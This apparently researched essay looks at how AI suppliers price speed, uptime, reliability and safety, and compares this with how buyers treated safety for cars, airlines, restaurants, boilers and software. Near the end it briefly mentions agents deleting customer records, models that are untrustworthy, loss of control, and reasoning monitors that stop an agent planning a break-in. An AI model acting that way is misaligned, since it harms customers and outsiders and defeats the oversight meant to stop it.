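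According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, a million tokens written by GPT-6 Astra cost $50 at the standard rate, $100 in Fast mode and $25 on two slower tiers. Anthropic's *Pricing* has the same ratios for Claude Opus 5.5. Google charges up to twice the standard rate for Priority access to Gemini, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a 75% premium on many open-weight models. (AWS is Amazon's cloud division.)

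| Supplier | Faster tier | Slower tiers | Uptime figure for the faster tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +100% on most recent models | −50% | 99.9% |
| Anthropic | +100% | −50% | None listed |
| Google (Gemini API) | +75% to +100% | −50% | None listed, but described as "high" |
| AWS (Bedrock) | +75% | −50% | None listed separately |

These premiums pay partly for speed. OpenAI renamed its Priority tier "Fast mode" in July 2026, and its *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the normal speed on GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the uptime commitment. Anthropic sells its fast mode only for its speed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock service tiers* promises a better place in the queue and, for most models, up to 25% faster output. Google comes closest to selling reliability alone. Its *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* mainly promises that other traffic won't push Priority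 requests aside at busy times.

OpenAI's prices give a rough cost for extra uptime. An illustration in OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* shows uptime of 99.5% for ordinary customers and 99.9% for those who reserve capacity. Over 30 days, that is 3.6 hours of downtime against 43 minutes. If Fast mode brings the same improvement, a company that spends $10,000 a month would pay another $10,000 to avoid about 2.9 hours of downtime, or roughly $3,500 an hour. That could be worth it for a bank whose customers can't make payments during an outage, but not for a firm that summarises documents overnight. An older version of OpenAI's page, *Priority Processing for API Customers*, limits the uptime commitment to enterprise customers, so smaller ones may pay the premium without getting the commitment.

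Some of the premium may cover the cost of the spare computers a supplier needs to keep queues short. If a host kept its computers 80% busy for standard customers and 46% busy for priority customers, each priority token would cost it about 74% more. The host can fill idle time with discounted work that it drops when demand rises, so the true difference is probably smaller. AWS charges its 75% premium even on models that any rival could host, where competition should limit the profit.

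At least some buyers pay for priority processing. Microsoft, which also charges a premium for it, names Adobe and the legal AI company Harvey as users. Both use the priority tier where slow answers would annoy people. But a list price doesn't show how many customers choose that tier.

### Reserving capacity

Large customers can also book capacity in advance. On OpenAI's Scale Tier, $300 a day buys 50,000 input tokens a minute on GPT-5.4, or 72 million a day. A customer who used all of them would pay $4.17 per million, compared with $2.50 at the standard rate and $5 in Fast mode. Reserving is therefore cheaper than Fast mode only for customers who use more than about 83% of the day's tokens.

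For newer models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets customers reserve an amount of spending per minute at list prices. A company that reserves $2 a minute commits to $2,880 a day. If it uses half of that on average, it pays twice the list price for each token. The premium comes from paying for unused capacity, so a company with steady demand pays a much smaller premium for reserved capacity than one whose demand is concentrated in a few hours.

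Anthropic used to sell a Priority Tier that targeted 99.5% uptime. According to its *Service tiers*, it no longer does, and standard requests get "best-effort availability". Customers who want a firmer promise can buy from a cloud company instead. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) announced reserved capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with a target of 99.5% uptime.

Anthropic's own service has been less dependable than that. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's availability was about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. The institute calls this substandard for business software and suggests that reliability could become a critical difference between suppliers. Yet Anthropic kept well over half of the spending on Vercel throughout that period. Buyers there evidently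 tolerated poor service reliability to get a model they preferred.

### What does a supplier owe after an outage?

A service-level agreement sets out what a supplier owes if it misses its uptime commitment, usually a credit against future bills. The table shows how much of the month's charges a customer gets back under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), under Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, and for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure. The Azure figures come from Redress Compliance, a consultancy.

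| Uptime in the month | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% to 99.9% | 10% | Nothing | 10% |
| 99% to 99.5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% to 99% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Below 95% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on an AI service and loses $5,000 for every hour the service is down. A ten-hour outage would reduce monthly uptime to 98.6%. The company would lose $50,000 and get a $2,500 credit from any of the three providers. AWS and Google Cloud make the credit the customer's only remedy, and customers have to claim it themselves and supply logs.

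The definitions of downtime reduce the refunds further. Google Cloud counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five consecutive minutes, so it would owe nothing if 4% of requests failed all month. For some models it commits to only 95% uptime, which allows 36 hours of downtime a month. AWS counts any five minutes in which a customer sends no requests as fully available, so a company that uses AI for 160 working hours a month could lose seven of them, still have 99% monthly uptime, and receive a credit of only 10%.

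These agreements don't cover bad answers. AWS even excludes outages caused by repeated crashes in a model's own software. Redress Compliance notes that Azure's agreement doesn't cover a decline in the model's quality, and advises customers to stay on a fixed version and test any upgrade before switching.

### Paying only for results

Labs normally charge for tokens whether or not the answer is right. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, bases usage fees on OpenAI's own calculation of use. One reason is that the seller can't see what an answer is worth. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026) notes that a provider doesn't know how customers divide their tokens between trivial requests and ones that save hours of work. A company with $60 at stake in each job therefore pays the same token price as one with 60 cents at stake.

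A seller can instead charge for each completed job. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 1,000 questions and costs the seller 30 cents per question to run. The table compares charging 50 cents per attempt with charging $1 per question resolved.

| | Agent resolves 50% | Agent resolves 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt: buyer pays | $500 | $500 |
| Per attempt: seller's profit | $200 | $200 |
| Per result: buyer pays | $500 | $750 |
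| Per result: seller's profit | $200 | $450 |

When the buyer pays per attempt, a better agent earns the seller more only if the seller raises its price, and the seller first has to convince buyers that the agent is better. When the buyer pays $1 per result, raising the success rate from 50% to 75% on 1,000 questions earns the seller $250 more at the same price. The seller would therefore pay up to 25 cents more per question for a model that achieved this. The buyer no longer has to judge the model in advance, which solves much of the problem of hidden quality.

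This kind of pricing works only if both sides agree on what counts as a result. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. Its definition of "resolved" has included conversations in which the customer leaves without asking for more help. Some of those customers got a good answer, but others may have believed a wrong one or given up.

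Payment per result also shifts only the cost of failed attempts to the seller. If an agent wrongly promises a customer a $500 refund, the seller forgoes $1, but the buyer may have to honour the promise. In the value formula from earlier, the buyer no longer pays *c* for failures but still bears *L*.

Sellers take on a new risk too. In the example, the seller loses money on any customer whose questions the agent resolves less than 30% of the time. Companies with difficult questions and messy records have the most to gain from paying per result, so a seller may have to vet its customers or limit the offer to simple jobs.

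Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, favours payment for completed work and told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that she would love "to get us away from token-counting". But OpenAI still priced GPT-6.2, released in November, by the token.

### What labs will guarantee

Labs accept some legal risk for their customers. In 2023 and early 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began promising to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. This promise, called an indemnity, generally doesn't apply if the customer deliberately sought infringing material or switched off the safeguards.

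Standard contracts have given customers much less protection against mistakes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms in 2025 disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and broadly limited each company's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $120,000 a year and lost $2 million when an agent deleted its records could recover at most $120,000, and only if it proved that the lab had broken the contract. Neither lab's standard terms offered compensation for a wrong answer or for damage by an agent. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private.

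Labs have good reason to cover copyright claims first, because they choose the training data and can filter the output, so they control much of the risk. The damage from a wrong answer depends mostly on what the customer does with it, which the lab can't see. A lab that offered to pay for every mistake would also attract customers who don't check the answers.

Copyright indemnity usually comes with the product at no separate price, but OpenAI and Anthropic charge extra to control where data is processed. OpenAI charges 10% more to process data in a chosen region on eligible recent models, and Anthropic charges 10% more to process it only in the United States. Some companies need this for legal reasons, but it doesn't improve the answers.

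### Insurance against AI failures

Insurers can take on the risk of poor AI performance when a lab won't. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for AI performance since 2018. Typically, the company selling the AI promises its customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re bears the cost if the system falls short. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that pays out if a model does much worse than in an initial assessment. A newer American firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links its insurance to audits against its own safety standard, AIUC-1.

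Other insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A business whose insurer adopts them may have to buy separate cover or carry the risk itself.

If insurers charged less to cover safer AI systems, buyers would have a direct measure of what safety is worth. But insurers tend to quote for this cover case by case, so there is no public price list as there is for faster service, and outsiders can't easily check whether safer systems cost less to insure.

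Insurers may also find it hard to work out the right discount. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a safer one has a 1 in 2,000 chance. The safer agent should cost $500 a year less to insure. To confirm the difference from claims alone, an insurer would need many thousands of year-long policies, and by then both agents would be obsolete. So it has to rely on tests and audits, much as early boiler insurers relied on inspections.

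Many customers also use the same few models. If 1,000 insured companies rely on one model and an update makes it worse, they could all claim at once. That gives insurers a reason to exclude AI or set low limits even when the average loss is small.

### An auction with a minimum quality

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a platform that would put a price on task reliability. A buyer with many similar jobs sets a minimum average score, such as 90% correct. Suppliers bid a price per job, and the platform sends most jobs to the lowest bidder that seems to meet the minimum. It grades each answer, so it gradually learns which suppliers meet the minimum.

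The winner is paid roughly the second-lowest qualified bid, not its own. Suppose a job costs one supplier 1 cent and its only rival 4 cents, and the rival bids its cost. The first supplier gets 4 cents whether it bids 1 cent or 3, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its costs, and if it bids 5 cents it loses the job. Each supplier's safest strategy is to bid its best estimate of its own cost.

Here is how such an auction could reveal the price of reliability:

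| Supplier | Correct answers | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10 cents |
| B | 99% | 15 cents |
| C | 99.5% | 40 cents |

A buyer who asks for 90% gets supplier A and pays 15 cents, because B is the next cheapest. A buyer who asks for 98% gets B and pays 40 cents. That buyer pays 25 cents more for the stricter guarantee, although B's costs are only 5 cents above A's. A buyer who asks for 99.2% can only get C and pays the platform's maximum price. So suppliers earn a premium when few rivals can meet the standard cheaply, and they earn nothing extra for exceeding it.

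The platform needs a lot of answers to learn who qualifies. A supplier stays in the running as long as its average score plus a margin *β* reaches the minimum, where

*β* = √[ln(2π²*Nm*²/3*δ*) / 2*m*]

Here *N* is the number of suppliers, *m* is the number of that supplier's answers graded so far, and *δ* is the accepted risk of wrongly excluding a good supplier. With four suppliers and a *δ* of 5%, the margin is 28 percentage points after 100 answers and 3.5 points after 10,000. In one simulation, a model that fell 3.7 points short of the minimum wasn't excluded until the platform had handled about 11,000 jobs.

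Rontogiannis and colleagues tested the design with recorded answers from small Llama and Qwen models. By the end, at least 96% of jobs went to the cheapest qualified supplier. Buyers paid 10% less than the list price for science questions but 51% more for school mathematics. Three suppliers qualified in mathematics and only two in science, so the number of competitors mattered less than how close their costs were. The simulation assumed that every supplier's costs were its list price divided by 1.25, so these percentages are weak evidence of what real buyers would pay. The minimum accuracy for science questions was also only 14.5%, far below what most businesses would accept.

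The guarantee applies to the average, and a buyer who gets a wrong answer receives no compensation. The platform also works best when software can grade the answers, such as code with automated tests. Buyers can easily catch mistakes and try again on those jobs, so a more reliable model is worth least there. They would pay much more for reliability in a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, but the platform would first need a dependable way to grade that work.

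### Is there a price for protecting other people?

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is available only to organisations in those fields that apply for access. In fast mode, both cost $16 per million tokens read and $80 per million written, so the safeguards, which mostly protect people other than the customer, add nothing to the price.

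Most customers can't choose Mythos, so the equal prices don't show that they place no value on the safeguards. But no supplier here offers a tier that costs more because the model is less likely to harm outsiders, so the safety of third parties doesn't seem to have a price. Uptime has a list price, as do finished jobs that are easy to check, while correct answers to hard questions have at most a privately negotiated price.

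## When have buyers paid for safety in other markets?

Buyers in other markets have often paid for safety when they could see it. But where safety improved most, a law, an insurer or a group of large customers usually set a minimum for every seller eventually, so the safest seller could charge little extra.

Suppose a safety device costs a carmaker $200 and is worth $500 to each buyer. If only one carmaker offers it, that company can charge up to $500 more and earn up to $300 extra per car. If every carmaker has to fit the device, competition pushes the extra price down to about $200. Buyers still pay for the device, and many more of them get it, but no carmaker profits from it.

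### Did Ford's safety campaign fail?

In September 1955 Ford began advertising its 1956 cars partly on safety, which no carmaker had done on that scale before. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for the theme, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US road-safety agency. Every car came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way in a crash. Seat belts and dashboard padding were optional, at $25 for both or $16 for the padding alone.

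Buyers had no good way to judge a seat belt. Many believed they would be safer if a crash threw them out of the car, but Cornell University researchers had found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt in early 1956, and 26 failed, including some that Ford's rivals offered as options. The carmakers' trade association had helped block an independent standard.

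Even so, about one in seven Ford buyers ordered seat belts and 45% ordered padding. Only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year, though power steering cost much more. Ford ran short of belts because its suppliers, used to making about 50 buckles a month, had to make 1,000 a day.

Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford in late December, and by March Ford was running new advertisements without the safety theme. But Ronan shows that Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while that of General Motors, which makes Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8%. These figures don't support the conclusion many in the industry drew, that "Safety doesn't sell" (The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*). The campaign may even have helped, since Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own. Some Ford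 officials believed the campaign sold about 200,000 extra cars. If those buyers would otherwise have chosen another make, Ford's share without the campaign would have been about 25%, but nobody can check that.

Ronan's conclusion that safety does sell is also too strong. Six out of seven buyers turned down the belts, and Ford supplied them and the padding at cost, so it could profit only by selling more cars. Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate, later wrote that executives at General Motors, Ford's biggest rival, had pressed Ford to drop the campaign because they thought talk of crashes would put people off driving. If he was right, the campaign ended more because of General Motors than because of Ford's customers.

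### Seat belts by law, airbags by choice

In 1966, a year after Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety, Congress passed a law that let the federal government set minimum standards for new cars. Seat belts have been standard since 1968, according to Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt*.

The law required cars to have seat belts, but Arnould and Grabowski (1981) report in *Auto Safety Regulation* that fewer than 20% of occupants wore them. Belts already came with the car and took about two seconds to fasten, so most people must have thought that they wouldn't crash, or that a belt wouldn't help if they did.

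General Motors told the government in 1970 that it would put airbags in all its cars by 1975. In 1973 it cut its planned production of cars with airbags for the next two model years from 1 million to 150,000, and it ended up building about 10,000, all large models. The company blamed a lack of demand. But *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a 1982 background paper for Congress, reports that company officials admitted they had done too little to promote airbags.

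The consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton later interviewed dealers and consumers to find out what had gone wrong. Its report, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), concluded that a seller would first have to calm buyers' fears and doubts about the technology. So the episode doesn't show that informed buyers would have refused to pay.

### How much did people pay for airbags?

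Economists estimate what people pay for safety by comparing the prices of cars with different risks. Suppose an airbag lowers a driver's risk of dying by 20 in a million per year, or 1 in 5,000 over ten years. If buyers pay $2,000 more for a car with an airbag, 5,000 of them together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life.

Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, were the first to apply this method to cars. They estimated how a car's price varied with its risk when its other measured features stayed the same, and got a value of $3.357 million in 1986 dollars, or about $6.7 million in 2010 dollars. A similar analysis of almost 3,000 households in a US Energy Department survey gave $2.6 million to $3.7 million. But safer cars, like more reliable AI models, may also be better in ways the data don't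 measure, so buyers may be paying partly for those other qualities.

Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, avoided much of this problem by comparing used cars of the same model made just before and just after it got airbags. They estimate that in 1991 a driver's airbag added $2,000 to $8,000 to a car's price, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by $300 to $1,100 a year, and by the early 2000s it was below zero.

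These estimates are imprecise, but there are good reasons for the premium to have fallen. When airbags were rare, they went to the people who valued them most. As they became common, sellers had to sell to people who valued them less. News in 1996 and 1997 about the danger to young children and short drivers also made some people distrust airbags.

Whether buyers or regulators drove the spread of airbags is still open to argument. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, credit buyers, who became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes one such crash in March 1990, in which two Chryslers collided on a Virginia hilltop at a closing speed of 70 miles per hour and both drivers walked away. But Chrysler said it had fitted airbags across its range mainly because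 of regulation.

Both explanations can be partly right. From the 1990 model year, federal rules required every new car to have a driver's airbag or automatic seat belts. Rohlfs and colleagues note that consumers in focus groups consistently preferred airbags. So the government set the minimum, and buyers influenced how carmakers met it. A 1991 law then made airbags compulsory, starting with driver's airbags in cars by the 1996 model year.

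People may also respond to a safer car by driving less carefully. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but that these had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. It suggests that drivers responded to the extra safety by travelling faster. Rohlfs and colleagues did find that airbags reduced deaths, so drivers may have given up only part of the benefit. Similarly, an office worker who stops checking a better AI model's answers gives up some of the added reliability to save time.

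### What crash ratings changed

The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s and added star ratings in the early 1990s. A European programme, Euro NCAP, followed in 1997. One of the first cars it tested, the Rover 100, got a single star. Rover stopped making it within about a year, though the design dated from 1980 and was near the end of its life anyway.

Carmakers had complained that Euro NCAP's standards were too strict for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo did so within months. In 2001 a Renault became the first to earn five, and within a few years five stars were common. High ratings stopped distinguishing cars until testers made the tests harder. In 2012, for example, an insurer-funded American institute introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. The first 11 cars tested were all from luxury or near-luxury brands, and only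 three did well.

Carmakers responded much less to ratings of pedestrian safety than to ratings of occupant safety. For years, many cars with excellent occupant scores from Euro NCAP did poorly on its test of how badly a car would injure a pedestrian. Pedestrian protection became a bigger commercial concern after European law set minimum standards in 2005 and Euro NCAP made it part of the overall rating in 2009.

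Buyers who want to protect themselves can make other people less safe, as when a family buys a heavy car for safety. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer found in *Pounds That Kill* (2014) that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47%.

### Why don't airlines advertise safety?

Airlines rarely compare their safety records in public, even though passengers worry a lot about plane crashes. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage cites a 1978 study in which people dreaded commercial aviation more than any of 29 other risks, including handguns and motorcycles. Airlines of the same type and region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records.

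Shaked and Sutton argued that firms selling the same quality have to compete on price, so in theory airlines should want to differ in safety. In Savage's model, a very safe airline and a less safe one can both make a profit if the most safety-conscious passengers value safety roughly twice as much as the least safety-conscious. He gives several reasons why airlines don't differ in this way.

Crashes are too rare to show which airline is safer. Suppose one airline averages a fatal crash every 10 years and another every 20. In more than half of all decades, the safer airline would have at least as many crashes as the other. Passengers can avoid a notoriously bad airline, but they can't rank the rest.

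Advertising safety could also backfire. An airline that boasts about it reminds people that planes crash, and may drive customers away from the whole industry. Airlines can more easily compete on flight times and legroom, which passengers can check when they book. In Nader's account, General Motors executives worried that Ford's safety campaign would likewise put people off buying cars.

Airlines lose some business after a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after crashes with the demand they would have expected without them. They found little or no effect before the US government deregulated airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Savage puts the loss in their data at 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's.

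Shareholders lost little as well. Moses and Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* reports that, in the same research, a crash reduced an airline's market value by $4.5 million on average, compared with about $40 million in lost revenue for a typical jet airline. Insurance covered most of the direct costs. The drop in market value was statistically significant but tiny compared with the harm to society.

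Investors seemed to care who was to blame. In a study described in the policy magazine *Regulation* (1987), airline share prices fell by 2.4%, or $7.3 million per crash, when pilots were at fault, and didn't react to other crashes. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that aircraft makers lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the plane's structure. Some of that loss came from expected lawsuits and regulation, but he thinks market forces also played a part.

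A crash can also hurt other airlines. Savage cites research from Taiwan in which the airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, while its rivals temporarily lost 5%. A careful airline therefore has a reason to support rules that bind careless ones. Without such rules, an airline close to bankruptcy could cut maintenance, charge its usual fares and hope that any crash came later. Minimum standards prevent some of this, but they also raise fares, so some people who would have accepted more risk can't afford to fly.

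### What happened when restaurants posted their grades?

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and in January 1998 the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores with tax records of revenue for 13,544 restaurants. Inspections happened at random times and cities adopted compulsory hygiene grade cards on different dates, so restaurants that had no card yet served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, while those with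 a C lost 1%. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

The restaurants with an A for hygiene may have gained customers rather than charged more. Jin and Leslie had no prices for individual restaurants, but restaurant prices in the Los Angeles area fell compared with those in other regions when the grade cards came in. They suggest that the cards increased competition by making restaurants easier to compare.

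An A also became close to a minimum standard. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the system began to 83% by 2002, while the share with a C fell from 5% to 0.2%, according to the Sacramento County Grand Jury (2003). Some of this improvement came from more lenient grading. After grade cards were introduced, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was only a point or two short.

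The effect on illness is disputed. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations* used a longer period and found a 13.1% fall in the first year. California Healthline's *Hospitalizations From Food-Borne Illnesses Decline in Los Angeles County* reports that admissions fell from 382 in 1997 to 280 in 2000.

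Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader rejected the 20% figure in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards arrived, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. They found the same drop in other Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading. This makes it doubtful that the cards prevented much illness, but it doesn't affect the finding that customers responded to them.

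Surveys hadn't predicted that response. Leslie told Nation's Restaurant News that people in cities without posted grades said they didn't really care about inspection results, whereas people in Los Angeles loved the cards. AI buyers already say they care about reliability, but the restaurant case suggests their current behaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do if they had a simple, trusted grade.

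### Boilers and electrical goods

In the nineteenth century, steam boilers often exploded and killed workers, passengers and neighbours. Trained inspectors could often spot cracks forming inside a boiler that a factory owner couldn't see. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sold insurance that included regular inspections.

Suppose a boiler has a 1 in 500 chance each year of an explosion that would cost its owner $50,000, an expected loss of $100. If a $30 inspection cuts the chance to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss falls to $25, and the insurer's total expected cost is $55. Any premium between $55 and $100 then leaves both the insurer and the owner better off. The insurer has a strong reason to inspect properly because it pays if the boiler explodes. Manufacturers would struggle to sell boilers that insurers rejected.

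Insurance mainly protected the owner's property, so it gave owners a weaker reason to protect other people. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state passed boiler rules two years later, and in the following decade the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that many states and cities wrote into law.

William Merrill founded a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical goods. Fire insurers funded it, and it became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers pay for its tests, just as websites paid for the TRUSTe privacy seal. But the insurers who funded the laboratory lost money when faulty wiring caused fires, and its inspectors make surprise visits to factories to check that later products match the one that passed.

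The laboratory's label shows only that a product met a minimum standard. A toaster that passes easily carries the same label as one that barely passes, so its maker can't use the label to charge more. But large shops may refuse to stock a toaster without the label, even though no general federal law requires it on every household appliance. American building and workplace rules also require approved equipment in many settings.

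### Why secure software rarely earned more

Software companies have sold insecure products for decades without losing many customers. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore explain why in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). Buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay more for it. The first product on the market also attracts users and outside developers, who attract more users, so a company can gain more by releasing early and fixing flaws later.

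Anderson and Moore also stress that the people who could prevent harm often don't suffer it. If criminals take over a home computer and use it to attack a company's website, the computer's owner may not notice. Similarly, British banks could more easily blame customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, while American banks generally had to refund them. Yet British banks suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff became careless when they knew complaints would be dismissed.

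New laws made security failures more visible. From 2003, California required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data, and other states followed. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Investors reacted only mildly to breaches. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that a company's shares fell by about 0.6% on the day it announced one.

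Customers have also stayed after large failures. In 2017 hackers stole data about roughly 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Its revenue still grew by about 1% the next year, but its main customers are lenders and other businesses, and most of the people whose data was stolen had never chosen it. The heaviest penalty was a settlement with regulators of up to $700 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This harmed CrowdStrike's customers directly, yet the company reported soon afterwards that it was still keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers.

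Large buyers now commonly require a SOC 2 report or similar audit before they sign a contract. Card companies impose security rules on shops that accept their cards, and many insurers won't cover a company that lets staff log in with only a password. These conditions mostly set a minimum standard. A small supplier may lose a contract because it has no audit report, but a supplier that passes comfortably usually can't charge more than one that barely passes.

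Some software companies charge extra for security features, such as letting a business manage all its staff's logins in one place. Buyers can see that feature and use it every day, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the code has fewer hidden flaws.

### Comparing the five markets with AI

| Market | Could buyers see safety? | Who bore the harm? | Premium or lost sales | Who set the minimum? |
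|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Poorly, until crash ratings | Occupants and other road users | Driver's airbags added $2,000–$8,000 in 1991, but nothing by the early 2000s | Government |
| Airlines | Only for notoriously bad airlines | Mostly passengers | A crash cost 10–15% of one month's traffic | Government |
| Restaurants | Yes, once grades were in the window | Diners | An A raised revenue by 5.7% | Inspectors, then customers who expected an A |
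| Boilers and electrical goods | Through inspectors and labels | Owners, workers and neighbours | Sellers without approval struggled to sell | Insurers, retailers and government |
| Software | Rarely | Users and people whose data was stolen | Shares fell about 0.6% after a breach | Large customers, insurers and government |

Buyers paid the clearest premium for airbags, but it disappeared as airbags became common. Restaurants gained from an A hygiene grade, but the grade distinguished them less as more restaurants earned it. A safety premium therefore seems to last only while rivals can't copy the improvement, or while testers keep raising the standard. In AI, rivals usually match a better model within months, so a lab would have little time to profit from one improvement.

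AI's everyday mistakes are most like poor restaurant hygiene, because an inspector can find them often enough to give a useful grade. A public grade for accuracy on invoices or customer service could move business towards better suppliers quickly, though suppliers would probably aim just above the pass mark. AI disasters are more like plane crashes, which are too rare for buyers to use in ranking suppliers. Aviation regulators have an easier job than AI regulators, because aircraft designs change slowly and official investigators publish the causes of crashes.

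Insurers could do for AI what they did for boilers if inspections could reliably find a model's dangerous faults. A boiler inspector knows what a crack looks like and why it matters, but nobody can yet inspect a large AI model that way. Boilers also fail one at a time, while customers of the same AI model could all make claims at once.

Software security is the closest match to AI overall. Like software vendors, AI suppliers release products quickly, limit their liability in contracts and sell something whose flaws buyers can't see. Most customers stayed after the failures at Equifax and CrowdStrike, and after the break-ins of 2026. AI buyers can switch suppliers more easily than most software buyers could, so they could punish a careless supplier faster if a safer one were available.

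## Would a reliability premium make AI labs safer?

A reliability premium would pay labs to prevent harm to their customers. Other people would become safer only where the same work also protects them, or where the law makes labs or their customers pay for harm to outsiders.

### Who gains from safety work?

The table sorts safety work by whom it mainly protects. Loss of control means AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them.

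| Safety work | Who mainly benefits | Why a buyer might pay for it | How much a premium would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers, and agents that follow instructions | The buyer | Mistakes cost the buyer money | Most |
| Safeguards against misuse, such as hacking or weapon-making | Mostly third parties | Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity | Some |
| Preventing large-scale loss of control | Everyone | The buyer's own small share of the risk | Hardly any |

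Suppose an AI lab could spend $20 million a year on research that would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. On average, the research would save the world $100 million a year, five times its cost. A bank that would bear 1/100,000 of the damage would gain only $1,000 a year, and it would gain that even if it bought its AI from another lab. The bank therefore has almost no reason to pay more to the lab that does the research.

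Safeguards against misuse fall in between, because some misuse also harms the buyer.

### The case for a "race to the top"

Even so, Anthropic's leaders think competition can spread safety, because rivals would have to match a safer lab. According to the essay *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Anthropic's co-founder and chief technology officer sees starting a race to the top on safety as core to the company's mission.

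The essay criticizes the idea but accepts that customer pressure fixes some problems. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable, and labs hurry to repair it, though customers can complain only about failures they notice. When the essay was written, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models that were untrustworthy in ways neither company wanted, and the essay expected a fix at one to put pressure on the other.

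The argument is stronger if the same techniques prevent both everyday mistakes and disasters, which is what Amodei meant by "synergies". A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and stops it before it deletes a customer's files might also stop an agent that plans to break into another company. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding this kind of monitoring. If a monitor costs $100 million to build and customers will pay $80 million to avoid everyday mistakes, the lab needs only $20 million from other sources.

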